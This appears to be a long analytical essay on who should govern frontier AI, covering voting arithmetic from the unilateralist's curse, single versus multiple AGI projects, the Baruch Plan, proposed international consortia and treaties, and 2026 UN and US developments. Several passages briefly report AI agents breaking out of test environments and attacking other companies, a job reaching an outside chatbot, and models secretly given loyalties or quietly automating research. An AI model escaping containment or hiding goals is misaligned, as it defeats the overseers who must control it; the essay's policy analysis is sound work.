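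He also relies on what he calls a race to the top, in which companies compete to be safer. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few of these messages, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is describing his own company's influence, so his account needs outside support. In November, two months after Anthropic's commitment, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would begin similar work at OpenAI. That fits his account, but the White House had also called for embedded evaluators, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government.

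Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the AI industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. If everyone slowed down equally, the leader would stay in front. This is a reason to have someone else set the pace, not a reason against slowing down. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise calls for government intervention as well as collective action by the companies. But in September, just after agreeing with President Xi to share information about AI dangers, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China, Condon reported.

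### Honest mistakes by many deciders

Developers with no wish to race could still release dangerous systems, because the one that acts will tend to be the one least worried about the risk. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates this with the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

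In the model, each agent estimates the value of an action and acts if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors but no bias. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts by mistake 16% of the time. With five agents, the chance that at least one acts is 58%, because the outcome depends on the highest estimate instead of the average.

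A simpler version has five AI developers, each with a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe. If their errors are independent, there is a 59% chance (0.9^5) that all five hold back and a 41% chance that at least one releases it. If each would also wrongly object to a safe system 10% of the time, the results depend heavily on who has to agree.

| Rule | Dangerous system released | Safe system blocked |
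|---|---|---|
| Any one of five can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| One body decides | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of five decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one of five can veto | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority does well in both columns because it is wrong only when at least three of the five make the same mistake. The chance of that is 10 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^2 + 5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 + 0.1^5, or 0.86%.

One body does better than five independent developers only because a dangerous system has fewer chances to be approved. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that the tallest person decides, which removes the group's tendency to act too often but doesn't protect against that person's errors. The advantage disappears if a developer submits the same dangerous system five times and the body judges it afresh each time, because the chance of eventual approval is then back to 41%. The body should therefore count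 earlier refusals as evidence and require a real change before reconsidering.

### When a veto is worth having

When anyone can veto a release, the most pessimistic person decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the reverse form of the curse that affects free release. In Norse myth, for example, the god Baldr can return from the dead if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses.

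Replacing a majority vote with a veto for each member lowers wrongful releases by about 0.86 percentage points and raises wrongful refusals by about 40 points. If dangerous and safe systems are equally common, the veto is worthwhile only when a wrongful release does at least 47 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. If one system in a hundred is dangerous, the threshold rises to about 4,600 times. A system that could help someone start a pandemic might meet that threshold, but an ordinary coding assistant would not. A wrongful refusal is also easier to correct than a wrongful release, because the members can change their minds later, but nobody can recall a model once copies have spread.

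The outcome of a vote also depends on who votes. A vote among those able to take the action leaves out anyone who decided it was a bad idea before developing the ability. For AI, it would exclude a company that chose not to build superhuman systems because it considered them too dangerous. Letting everyone affected vote would correct this bias but add voters who know less about the systems.

Agents could also escape the curse without a central body if each assumed it was the most optimistic of the group and demanded stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, where a lone agent would act on any estimate above zero, the best threshold is 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore objects to treating the curse as a flaw that affects every kind of agent. This solution would be hard for AI companies, because each would have to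 guess how many others could release a similar system and then give up sales based on that guess.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without the group's consent. Bostrom and colleagues take this objection seriously and discuss the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have opposed it. They reply that people may remember the rebels who succeeded and forget those who failed, and that other pressures in past societies may have discouraged independent action too much. The objection seems strongest inside a single AI project, where an employee who reports wrongdoing against colleagues' wishes may be the only check left.

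### When the errors are correlated

The voting percentages assume that members err independently. Suppose instead that half of each member's 10% error rate comes from a shared cause, such as a faulty test that all five rely on. Then all five are wrong together in 5% of cases, and in the other 95% each errs independently about 5.3% of the time.

Because the mistakes overlap, the chance that someone releases a dangerous system under free release falls from 41% to about 27%. But the chance that a majority approves it rises from 0.9% to 5.1%, and requiring all five members to agree lowers that only to 5.0%. If the members always made the same mistakes, every rule would have a 10% error rate, and having five members would not help.

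Bostrom and colleagues say that voting reduces bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent. The biases of five AI companies may not be, because shared causes are easy to find. METR examines more than one leading company, monitors trained on similar data can have the same blind spots, and every company profits from releasing its models.

A more varied panel could help even if each member were a worse judge. Five judges who each err 20% of the time, but independently, would wrongly approve a dangerous system 5.8% of the time, close to the 5.1% for the better-informed judges with the shared fault. An authority might therefore gain more from a reviewer with different methods and loyalties than from another expert trained at the same company.

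### Forethought's case against a single Western project

Voting rules limit mistakes by people who want the right result. A sole developer raises the further problem that the people in charge might use the AI for themselves. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares one Western project with several. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do.)

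Competition between Western companies would decrease, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still race each other, and regulation could have slowed separate companies anyway. The project would also lose the benefits of competition, such as companies examining each other's systems and publishing safety research to look responsible.

The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing power could give it a larger lead, which would leave more time to slow down at a dangerous moment. But the project might be bureaucratic and less inventive, and China could respond by pooling its own resources, stealing the project's models or blockading Taiwan. Stopping a project created to beat China would also be politically difficult, even with time to spare.

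Forethought worries most about concentrated power. The project would have more resources than any one company has now, and no commercial reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. It would also work more closely with the US government, since it would have only one president to deal with. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to discover whether someone had secretly trained the AI to be loyal to a small group. In the extreme case, that group could take control of the country and keep it permanently.

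Conspirators have more targets when there are several projects instead of one. If each of five projects has a 2% chance of being captured, the chance that somebody captures at least one is nearly 10%. But the conspirators would then face four other projects with comparable AI, whereas someone who captured a sole developer would face none. Having several projects protects people much less if one is far ahead of the others.

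Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would probably be harmful overall, because of this concentration of power. The researchers have little confidence in this view, but they also warn readers against being confident that centralising would be good. They wrote their note before AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked other companies. Those incidents strengthen the case for a common minimum standard of safety, but not obviously the case for a sole developer, since OpenAI's own controls failed.

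### Theft, sabotage and lost ideas

A sole developer would have fewer buildings and computer systems to protect, and probably government help in protecting them. If each of five projects has an independent 10% chance of having its model stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 41%. A sole developer would do better as long as its own risk stayed below 41%. Forethought notes that a more valuable target would attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready, and that a very large project could end up with more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. Its researchers think theft by minor groups would probably become less likely, but they are less sure about theft by China.

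Rivals who can't steal the model may try to destroy the project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that a state seeking AI dominance should expect sabotage. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. A rival could start with spying and covert attacks on training runs, then attack power plants or bomb data centres. They think a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke sabotage, because other states wouldn't accept permanent inferiority, and that it would be too large to hide.

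The threat of sabotage could be stabilising, since each state would hold back for fear of attack, but only if rivals notice a dangerous advance in time and know where to strike. Advances in AI are harder to track than nuclear missiles, which can be counted, because an important advance might be a better training method that spies never see. A state might also mistake an ordinary data centre for a dangerous project and attack too early. The argument is more convincing as a warning about one country's secret project than as a plan for keeping the peace. It also applies less to a project that rivals have joined, though a joint project would have its own problems.

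Fewer developers could also mean fewer safety ideas. If each of five companies had an independent 20% chance of finding an important safety technique in a given year, the chance that at least one found it would be 67%. A sole developer could employ five teams and keep some of this benefit, but their managers might share assumptions and stop work early if it seemed unpromising. Having several companies is an advantage only if they publish what they find, and a company may prefer to keep a cheap monitoring method to itself.

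### Safeguards for a single authority

Forethought suggests several safeguards for a central project, and *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes others against attack. The voting arithmetic is a reason to add one more, for the authority's own decisions.

| Danger | Safeguard | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The project gains political power | Bans on investing in media, political lobbying and paid advertising | The project may become strong enough to ignore them |
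| Insiders give the AI secret loyalties | Wide disclosure of capabilities and risk analyses | Few outsiders could spot a well-hidden loyalty |
| The public loses access to advanced AI | Many companies adapt and sell the project's models | The project can withdraw its models |
| Thieves copy the model | Government-level security | A more valuable target attracts better thieves |
| Rivals attack the project | Clear warnings about what would provoke sabotage, and data centres far from cities | Rivals may misjudge what they see |
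| The authority approves a dangerous system | A vote by reviewers with different methods | Shared errors, and pressure to approve |

Most of these depend on the project continuing to obey rules. A company that sells worse products than its rivals loses customers, but a sole developer can reverse a promise to sell its models whenever its leaders choose. Forethought had not seen a plan that came close to solving this problem.

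A licensing body would need fewer of these safeguards than a sole developer, because the companies it licensed would keep their own engineers and models. Those engineers could expose a dishonest regulator or help resist one. But the body would depend on those companies for much of its information and many of its recruits, which would give them ways to influence it. The body could also favour the leading company by setting requirements that smaller ones can't afford.

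A safeguard is stronger if the central project needs someone else's help to continue. A court that orders the project to stop relies on it to obey, but a legislature that votes its funding each year can stop it by doing nothing. The legislature would lose that power if the project could fund itself, so Forethought's suggestion to restrict the project's right to earn money may matter more than the rules on lobbying and advertising.

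## International designs for a single authority

A legislature can stop its own country's AI project by refusing to fund it, but it can't stop another country's project this way. International designs are meant to give several governments some control over the same project, or over every project in the world. Governments first seriously considered an international authority of this kind in 1946, for atomic energy.

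### The Baruch Plan

Early in 1946, the US State Department asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. They included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and a vice-president of General Electric. They expected only to list options with their strengths and weaknesses, but after seven weeks they had agreed on a plan, which they set out in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). Historians usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who headed the committee that received it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

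Acheson's committee saw little hope in outlawing atomic weapons and leaving enforcement to an agency with "merely police-like powers". Inspectors who found a government enriching uranium would have to work out whether it wanted fuel or bombs. The committee's consultants preferred an international agency that would do the dangerous work itself and leave the rest to governments and companies. Inspection would then be easier, because any dangerous plant the agency didn't run would be illegal, whatever its purpose.

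The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on June 14. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, manage every plant that could make dangerous quantities of bomb material, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Countries could still run research reactors and some power stations under licence. The Authority would spread its own plants around the world, so that no country had them all. It would also have to lead the world in atomic science, because otherwise it might not recognise a violation.

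Baruch also proposed that permanent members of the UN Security Council lose their veto over penalties for violations involving atomic energy. The UN Charter lets them veto even penalties against themselves. He warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which would leave too little time to argue about a response.

The American and Soviet governments disagreed about the order of the steps. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and share its know-how only once the controls were working. Within a week, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing stocks, as the American ambassador in Moscow noted in a telegram (Smith, 1946).

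Each plan's order of steps left one side exposed. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would give up its bombs before anyone could detect a secret Soviet programme. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would open its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States was still the only country with bombs, and the later stages might never come. If they didn't, the Soviet Union couldn't take back what foreigners had learned about its mines. The Americans would also take a risk by sharing information, but Acheson's committee estimated that their first disclosures would cut at most one year from the five a capable country would need to build a bomb.

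The rule against vetoes made agreement harder. Delegates privately called it "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. In December the commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The plan might have failed even with better terms. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The failure is therefore better evidence about the two governments than about the Authority's design.

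### One project that ends the race

In its 2017 strategy, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reasoned backwards from a good long-term future. Before people could take their time over larger decisions, someone would have to end the "acute risk period", in which any one of many AI projects could cause a catastrophe. The institute hoped that a careful project could do this, without needing an agreement between governments, by building a "minimal" aligned system with just enough ability for the job. It expected such a system to be easier to align than one trusted with everything.

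Yudkowsky calls a step of this kind a pivotal act. His deliberately crude example is having a system destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He uses the example only to indicate roughly how powerful the system would have to be, and doesn't recommend doing it.

The strategy leaves the design of the authority almost entirely to the project. The project's members are the people who build the system, and its leaders decide when to act. No law forbids other projects, but the action would stop them. Outsiders have no vote, no inspectors and no guaranteed share of the benefits, so they would have to trust the project's intentions as well as its engineering.

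The plan could also make a race more dangerous. In the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, teams take fewer precautions the more they mind losing, and a team has more reason to mind if it expects the winner to shut it down by force. The researcher Andrew Critch objected in 2022 that a company planning a pivotal act gives everyone else reason to distrust it. The institute has since turned to international agreements, and in 2025 its researchers drafted a treaty to stop every such project.

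### The Multinational AGI Consortium

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes the AI proposal closest to Baruch's Authority. The consortium would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Any country could sign the treaty, perhaps after the United States and China had led the way with a small group of supporters.

The treaty would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computation. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Governments would order cloud-computing companies to refuse larger runs, and would check on one another. Later they would keep a directory of advanced chips and restrict exports to countries outside the treaty. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue as before.

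Inside the consortium, researchers would first try to build systems about as capable as existing ones but provably safe. They would move on to more capable systems only if they succeeded; otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. They would work on computers cut off from the internet and could go to prison for revealing secrets. The paper suggests Singapore as a site because it is stable and on good terms with both the United States and China.

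All the signatories would share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect scientific discoveries first, perhaps including medical treatments, and these would cost little to share with one more country. Profits from general-purpose systems would come later and be harder to divide.

The paper gives no voting rule. A companion proposal, *Taking control* (2023), would let development go ahead once world leaders and AI experts determine that it would be safe and beneficial. That doesn't settle what happens if the experts disagree with the leaders, or if the American and Chinese leaders disagree with each other. This is a large gap because the consortium's main job is to decide when a system is safe enough to extend.

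Enforcement also has gaps, because a developer that owns its data centre does not rely on a cloud company that could refuse it service. The consortium's own research could also weaken the ban. If its scientists found a way to get the same ability from a smaller model, anyone who stole the method could apply it to a larger one. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose vetting research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

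They acknowledge that wide membership conflicts with secrecy, and suggest that many countries could join the ban while only a few took part in the most sensitive research. But a country left out of that research would have given up its own AI development without being able to see what replaced it. They also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each setting its own scientific direction. This would preserve some variety of ideas but create more places to guard.

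### A CERN for AI

In 2024, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, proposed a "CERN for AI". Countries and companies would pool resources to build advanced civilian AI in joint, well-protected facilities, and would share the benefits. He offered this as a vision to develop further, so it leaves some questions about membership and voting open.

The original CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has about two dozen member countries, which pay according to their national income but have one vote each on its council. CERN publishes its results and doesn't forbid anyone else to build a particle accelerator. It needs no inspectors, because few countries would pay for a rival to its largest machine.

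Advanced AI differs on most of these points. Several companies can already afford to build it, and a country that left the project with a copy of the model would gain far more than one that left with data on particle collisions. A CERN for AI would therefore need secrecy that CERN has never had. It would also be hard to persuade the United States, which would give up the most, to accept one vote per country. Without a ban on outside work, the project would be one more competitor, though perhaps a well-funded and careful one. CERN is therefore a better model for how countries might share the costs of AI than for how they would control it.

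### Forethought's international project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes the most detailed voting rules and takes Intelsat as its model. Countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites together, and the United States at first held most of the votes. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but Forethought leaves it out to make China more likely to join later.

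Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP outside the project, along with checks that the model can't do much AI research by itself. This limit is 1,000 times the consortium's. Countries that don't join but respect the limit would be "in good standing" and would get shares in the project, cheap access to some of its models and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that break the rules would lose all trade in AI.

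Votes would follow ownership.

| Shareholder | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founders | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Not clearly stated |
| Later investors | 23% | Countries only |

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or changing the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes. In its summary, Forethought also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, but its draft treaty does not include this condition.

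The omission matters because companies can own shares but can't vote. Suppose companies buy the whole 23%. If only voting shares count, and countries in good standing have votes, the United States holds 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, which is just over two-thirds, so it could change the treaty by itself. If every share counts towards the total, the nine founders together have 67%, and almost any one of them could block a decision that no country outside the group supported. Requiring six of the nine founders to agree would prevent the United States from changing the treaty alone, so the treaty should include that condition and state which shares count.

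Forethought also proposes physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it.

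The switches would give every founder a veto over the running system. That protects well against a takeover, but it also lets one government stop the project over an unrelated quarrel. The switches may also be unreliable. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said that anyone who claims absolute control of an AI kill switch "is fooling you" (IANS, *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks*, 2026). He was talking about AI that escapes control, but a switch could also fail because a government that ran half the data centres disconnected it.

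Forethought suggests that the United States might join to share costs, recruit foreign talent and get priority access to chips. Other countries could also press it to join. The Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold the machines that make the most advanced chips. Forethought says such threats seem unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close.

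The plan could speed up the technology it is meant to control, because the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts reaching AGI earlier in return for a lead big enough that the project could stop and start development at will. That trade is worthwhile only if the members use the lead to slow down. They might not if China stayed out, and Forethought thinks China is more likely to stay out of this project than one led by the United Nations.

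Forethought's later note tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible option, although its 2024 note judged that centralising Western AI would probably be harmful. These judgements conflict less than they appear to, because the 2024 note compared one project with several, while the later note also compares an international project with one that the US government controls alone. If a country is going to centralise anyway, giving eight others the power to restrain it reduces the harm.

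### Who can stop the project from inside

An international project would also need rules for its own staff. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes seven sets of such rules, but for a project under the US government that no other country would belong to. The government might be able to keep competitors out by claiming the computing power they need under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it direct scarce supplies, though experts dispute how far the law reaches.

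A board of technical experts would decide whether the project could train a new model or give an existing one more freedom. Congress would make the board's decisions binding. At each checkpoint the developers would have to make a positive case that continuing was safe, and either senior leaders or technical staff could call an emergency pause. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, so that the people managing the risk didn't evaluate their own work.

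The board depends on others for information. Hastings-Woodhouse would require reports at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability, and whenever effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts better algorithms, had grown by a set factor. OpenAI's own policy sets that factor at two, Anthropic's at four and Google DeepMind's at six. If effective compute grew a thousandfold, OpenAI's rule would trigger nine reports, Anthropic's four and Google DeepMind's three.

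For emergencies, the paper cites CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies use for urgent warnings. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour. But a fast warning helps only if the person who receives it can act on it. The OpenAI job that reached an outside chatbot in September kept running long after a person began checking it. Technical staff's power to call a pause may therefore be the most useful part of the scheme.

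The board would be weakest when its refusal mattered most, because a government that had started the project to beat its rivals would be reluctant to let experts stop it while it was ahead. Other countries would have no vote on an American board and little reason to trust it, so an international project would have to establish similar powers by treaty. It would then depend on its members staying even when they disliked a decision.

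### Forbidding instead of building

A central body could also stop dangerous development everywhere without building anything itself. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft a treaty of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They reject a joint project to build superintelligence because nobody yet knows how to align it, and an international body wouldn't either.

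The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. With only those two on the council, neither could outvote the other. Scher and colleagues want few governments on the council so that it can change the rules quickly. Every country would eventually have to join or comply. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the United States and China without global enforcement might last a couple of years.

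The treaty sets two thresholds for training runs and bans groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The comparison below between the thresholds and the chip limit assumes that each H100 does 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly half its rated speed in a common format.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
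|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to two weeks |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Two weeks to four years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | More than four years |

The largest unmonitored group of chips would need about four years to reach the prohibited size. A violator who combined 100 such groups could reach it in two weeks, so the coalition would have to track new chips and also find existing ones. Intelligence agencies and police would look for these through sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Voluntary registration wouldn't be enough, because the United States and China would suspect each other of hiding chips.

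At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips. They would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could eventually replace some of the visits.

The treaty also restricts research. The computation needed for a given ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10^24 operations now would need less than 10^22 in just over four years, and would not need approval. A ban on large runs would therefore soon fail unless governments also stopped work on better methods. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such work, so governments could track them through interviews and intelligence gathering. They concede that restricting research is normally a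 bad idea.

People could keep using existing AI models and developing specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Members might also get security guarantees and access to computing facilities. A country that refused to comply would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then other measures to disrupt its work, which could include sabotage.

The sequence of steps is less of an obstacle than it was in 1946. Both countries would stop at the same time, and neither would have to give up its existing models. The agreement would begin with transparency and confidence-building, which commit neither country to a halt. But the United States would lose its technological lead, and each country would let inspectors into facilities that may hold military or commercial secrets.

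Because the treaty would leave the chips in existence, a country that expelled the inspectors might start a large training run before anyone could stop it. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend the warning time to a decade or more, but it would also end most present uses of AI. The treaty's powers to track chips and researchers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might control superintelligence, which would be worse. That comparison assumes that the race would otherwise continue until someone built superintelligence, with little public oversight.

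Progress since 2025 has exposed a weaker point in the treaty, which mainly restricts training. Scher and colleagues say it would also have to restrict running models if AI could substantially automate AI research. OpenAI's agents already complete many of its shorter research tasks without help. A country could obey the training limits while its existing agents secretly searched for better methods, and interviews with human researchers might not reveal this.

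### When monitoring runs out

The usual objection to such a treaty is that it can't last, because someone will eventually find a method that needs little computing power or evade the inspectors. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept this in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also think a permanent ban would be undesirable, because they want humanity's descendants to explore the stars and become what they wish.

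They reply that a ban only has to give people enough time to find something better. They would prefer to use that time to develop biotechnology that makes people much more intelligent, so that future researchers could get the first superintelligence right without trial and error. Scher and colleagues suggest more conventional conditions for lifting the ban, including years of success in alignment research and a single AI project that the whole world monitors. Their inspecting body might therefore eventually hand over to a single developer.

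The biotechnology plan would take more than twenty years, because a child born with improved genes would need that long to become a researcher. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 3.5 billion in twenty years. A run that had needed 10^24 operations would then take one H100 less than a second. The trend is unlikely to continue that far, but even a small part of that decline would defeat the chip limits. If the research ban slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.2 a year, the same run would still need about 2.6 × 10^22 operations after twenty years, which is above the monitoring threshold. The time the treaty could provide would therefore depend largely on the research ban, which is harder to verify than the number of chips.

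Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that researchers studying existing models to make them safer might learn enough to build more efficient ones long before they know how to align them. Some of the research that would justify ending the ban could therefore undermine it.

### What governments said in September 2026

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, while only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On September 23, France convened the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

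*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that France's foreign minister asked countries to write common rules within the United Nations and create a worldwide system of AI governance. China's ambassador called for cooperation that gives development and security equal weight. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted people to keep control of AI but thought each state should decide its own controls.

The United States opposed any move towards a central authority. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A year earlier, he had rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts this position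 even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping. China does not oppose international oversight within the United Nations, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), but this commits it to much less than the inspections in Scher and colleagues' treaty would.

The experts and company heads who addressed the Council mostly asked for shared information and standards. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common ways to measure capabilities and report incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify commitments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, listed concentration of power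 among the main threats. Clement Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was hit by July's attack, wanted more open-source AI to keep a few companies or countries from controlling the technology. Open-source AI is hard to combine with a sole developer, and also with licensing, because anyone who can download a powerful model can escape the licensing body's control.

More than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, calling for binding international oversight of the most capable models. Singapore signed it, and *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Balakrishnan also asked the General Assembly to consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, and perhaps a new institution to set technical standards. His examples were the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates communications networks,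 and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites but has none of the ownership powers that Baruch wanted. He thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake.

A framework convention sets out general principles and institutions first and leaves the difficult commitments for later. This would let countries begin without agreeing on thresholds, votes or punishments. The United States could not veto a convention in the General Assembly, as it could a binding resolution in the Security Council, but it could decline to join, and a convention without the country with the leading AI companies would control very little. The delay is also a problem. Countries adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 but agreed on binding emissions cuts only in 1997. If AI methods keep improving threefold each year, the computation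 needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 240 during a five-year wait, and any limit negotiators first considered would be far too high by the end.

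## Permits, limits and access decisions by governments and companies

Negotiating a convention would take years, but a company can refuse to release its own model today, and a government can forbid a release within its own borders. The effect of such a veto depends on what triggers it, who decides, what evidence they use, whether the developer can appeal, and what happens to a developer that releases the model anyway.

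### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic held back its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and repair flaws in their software.

Anthropic alone judged the danger, set the aim of helping defenders and chose which organisations got access. Organisations it left out had no outside body to appeal to, and no American law required Anthropic to get a permit for a general release. Outsiders could check its reasons only afterwards. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

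Who gets access to a model affects who benefits from it. If the maintainers of a widely used program get the model, everyone who installs the repaired version is safer. If a bank uses it only on private systems, the bank and its customers get most of the benefit. A public body might weigh those cases differently from a company that also hopes to sell to the bank.

On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had moved from restricting who could use models of this class to restricting what they could use them for. This let far more people benefit, but an attacker who disguised a request well enough might still get the stronger model's help.

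A company's veto covers only its own models. Five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk.

### Promises to stop

Companies have also promised to hold back future models. A press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders lists three such promises. If they could no longer operate their systems safely, OpenAI said it would "halt further development" and Meta said it would "stop development". In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay new models if its technology outpaced its safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

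Sanders's office says none of the three companies has taken meaningful steps to act on its promise. That now looks too harsh on OpenAI, which paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. But each promise let the company decide whether the time had come to act, and none included a penalty for deciding wrongly.

The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary standards on September 29, including independent audits and protections against AI systems getting into places they shouldn't. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were among the signatories, and that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding.

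Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, so it gives nobody the power to refuse a release. Independent audits could still produce evidence that a later law would need.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled a bill, H.R. 10538 in the House, on September 23, 2026. Its three main parts are a permanent ban on superintelligence, a temporary pause on other advanced AI, and a permit system that would replace the pause.

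*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

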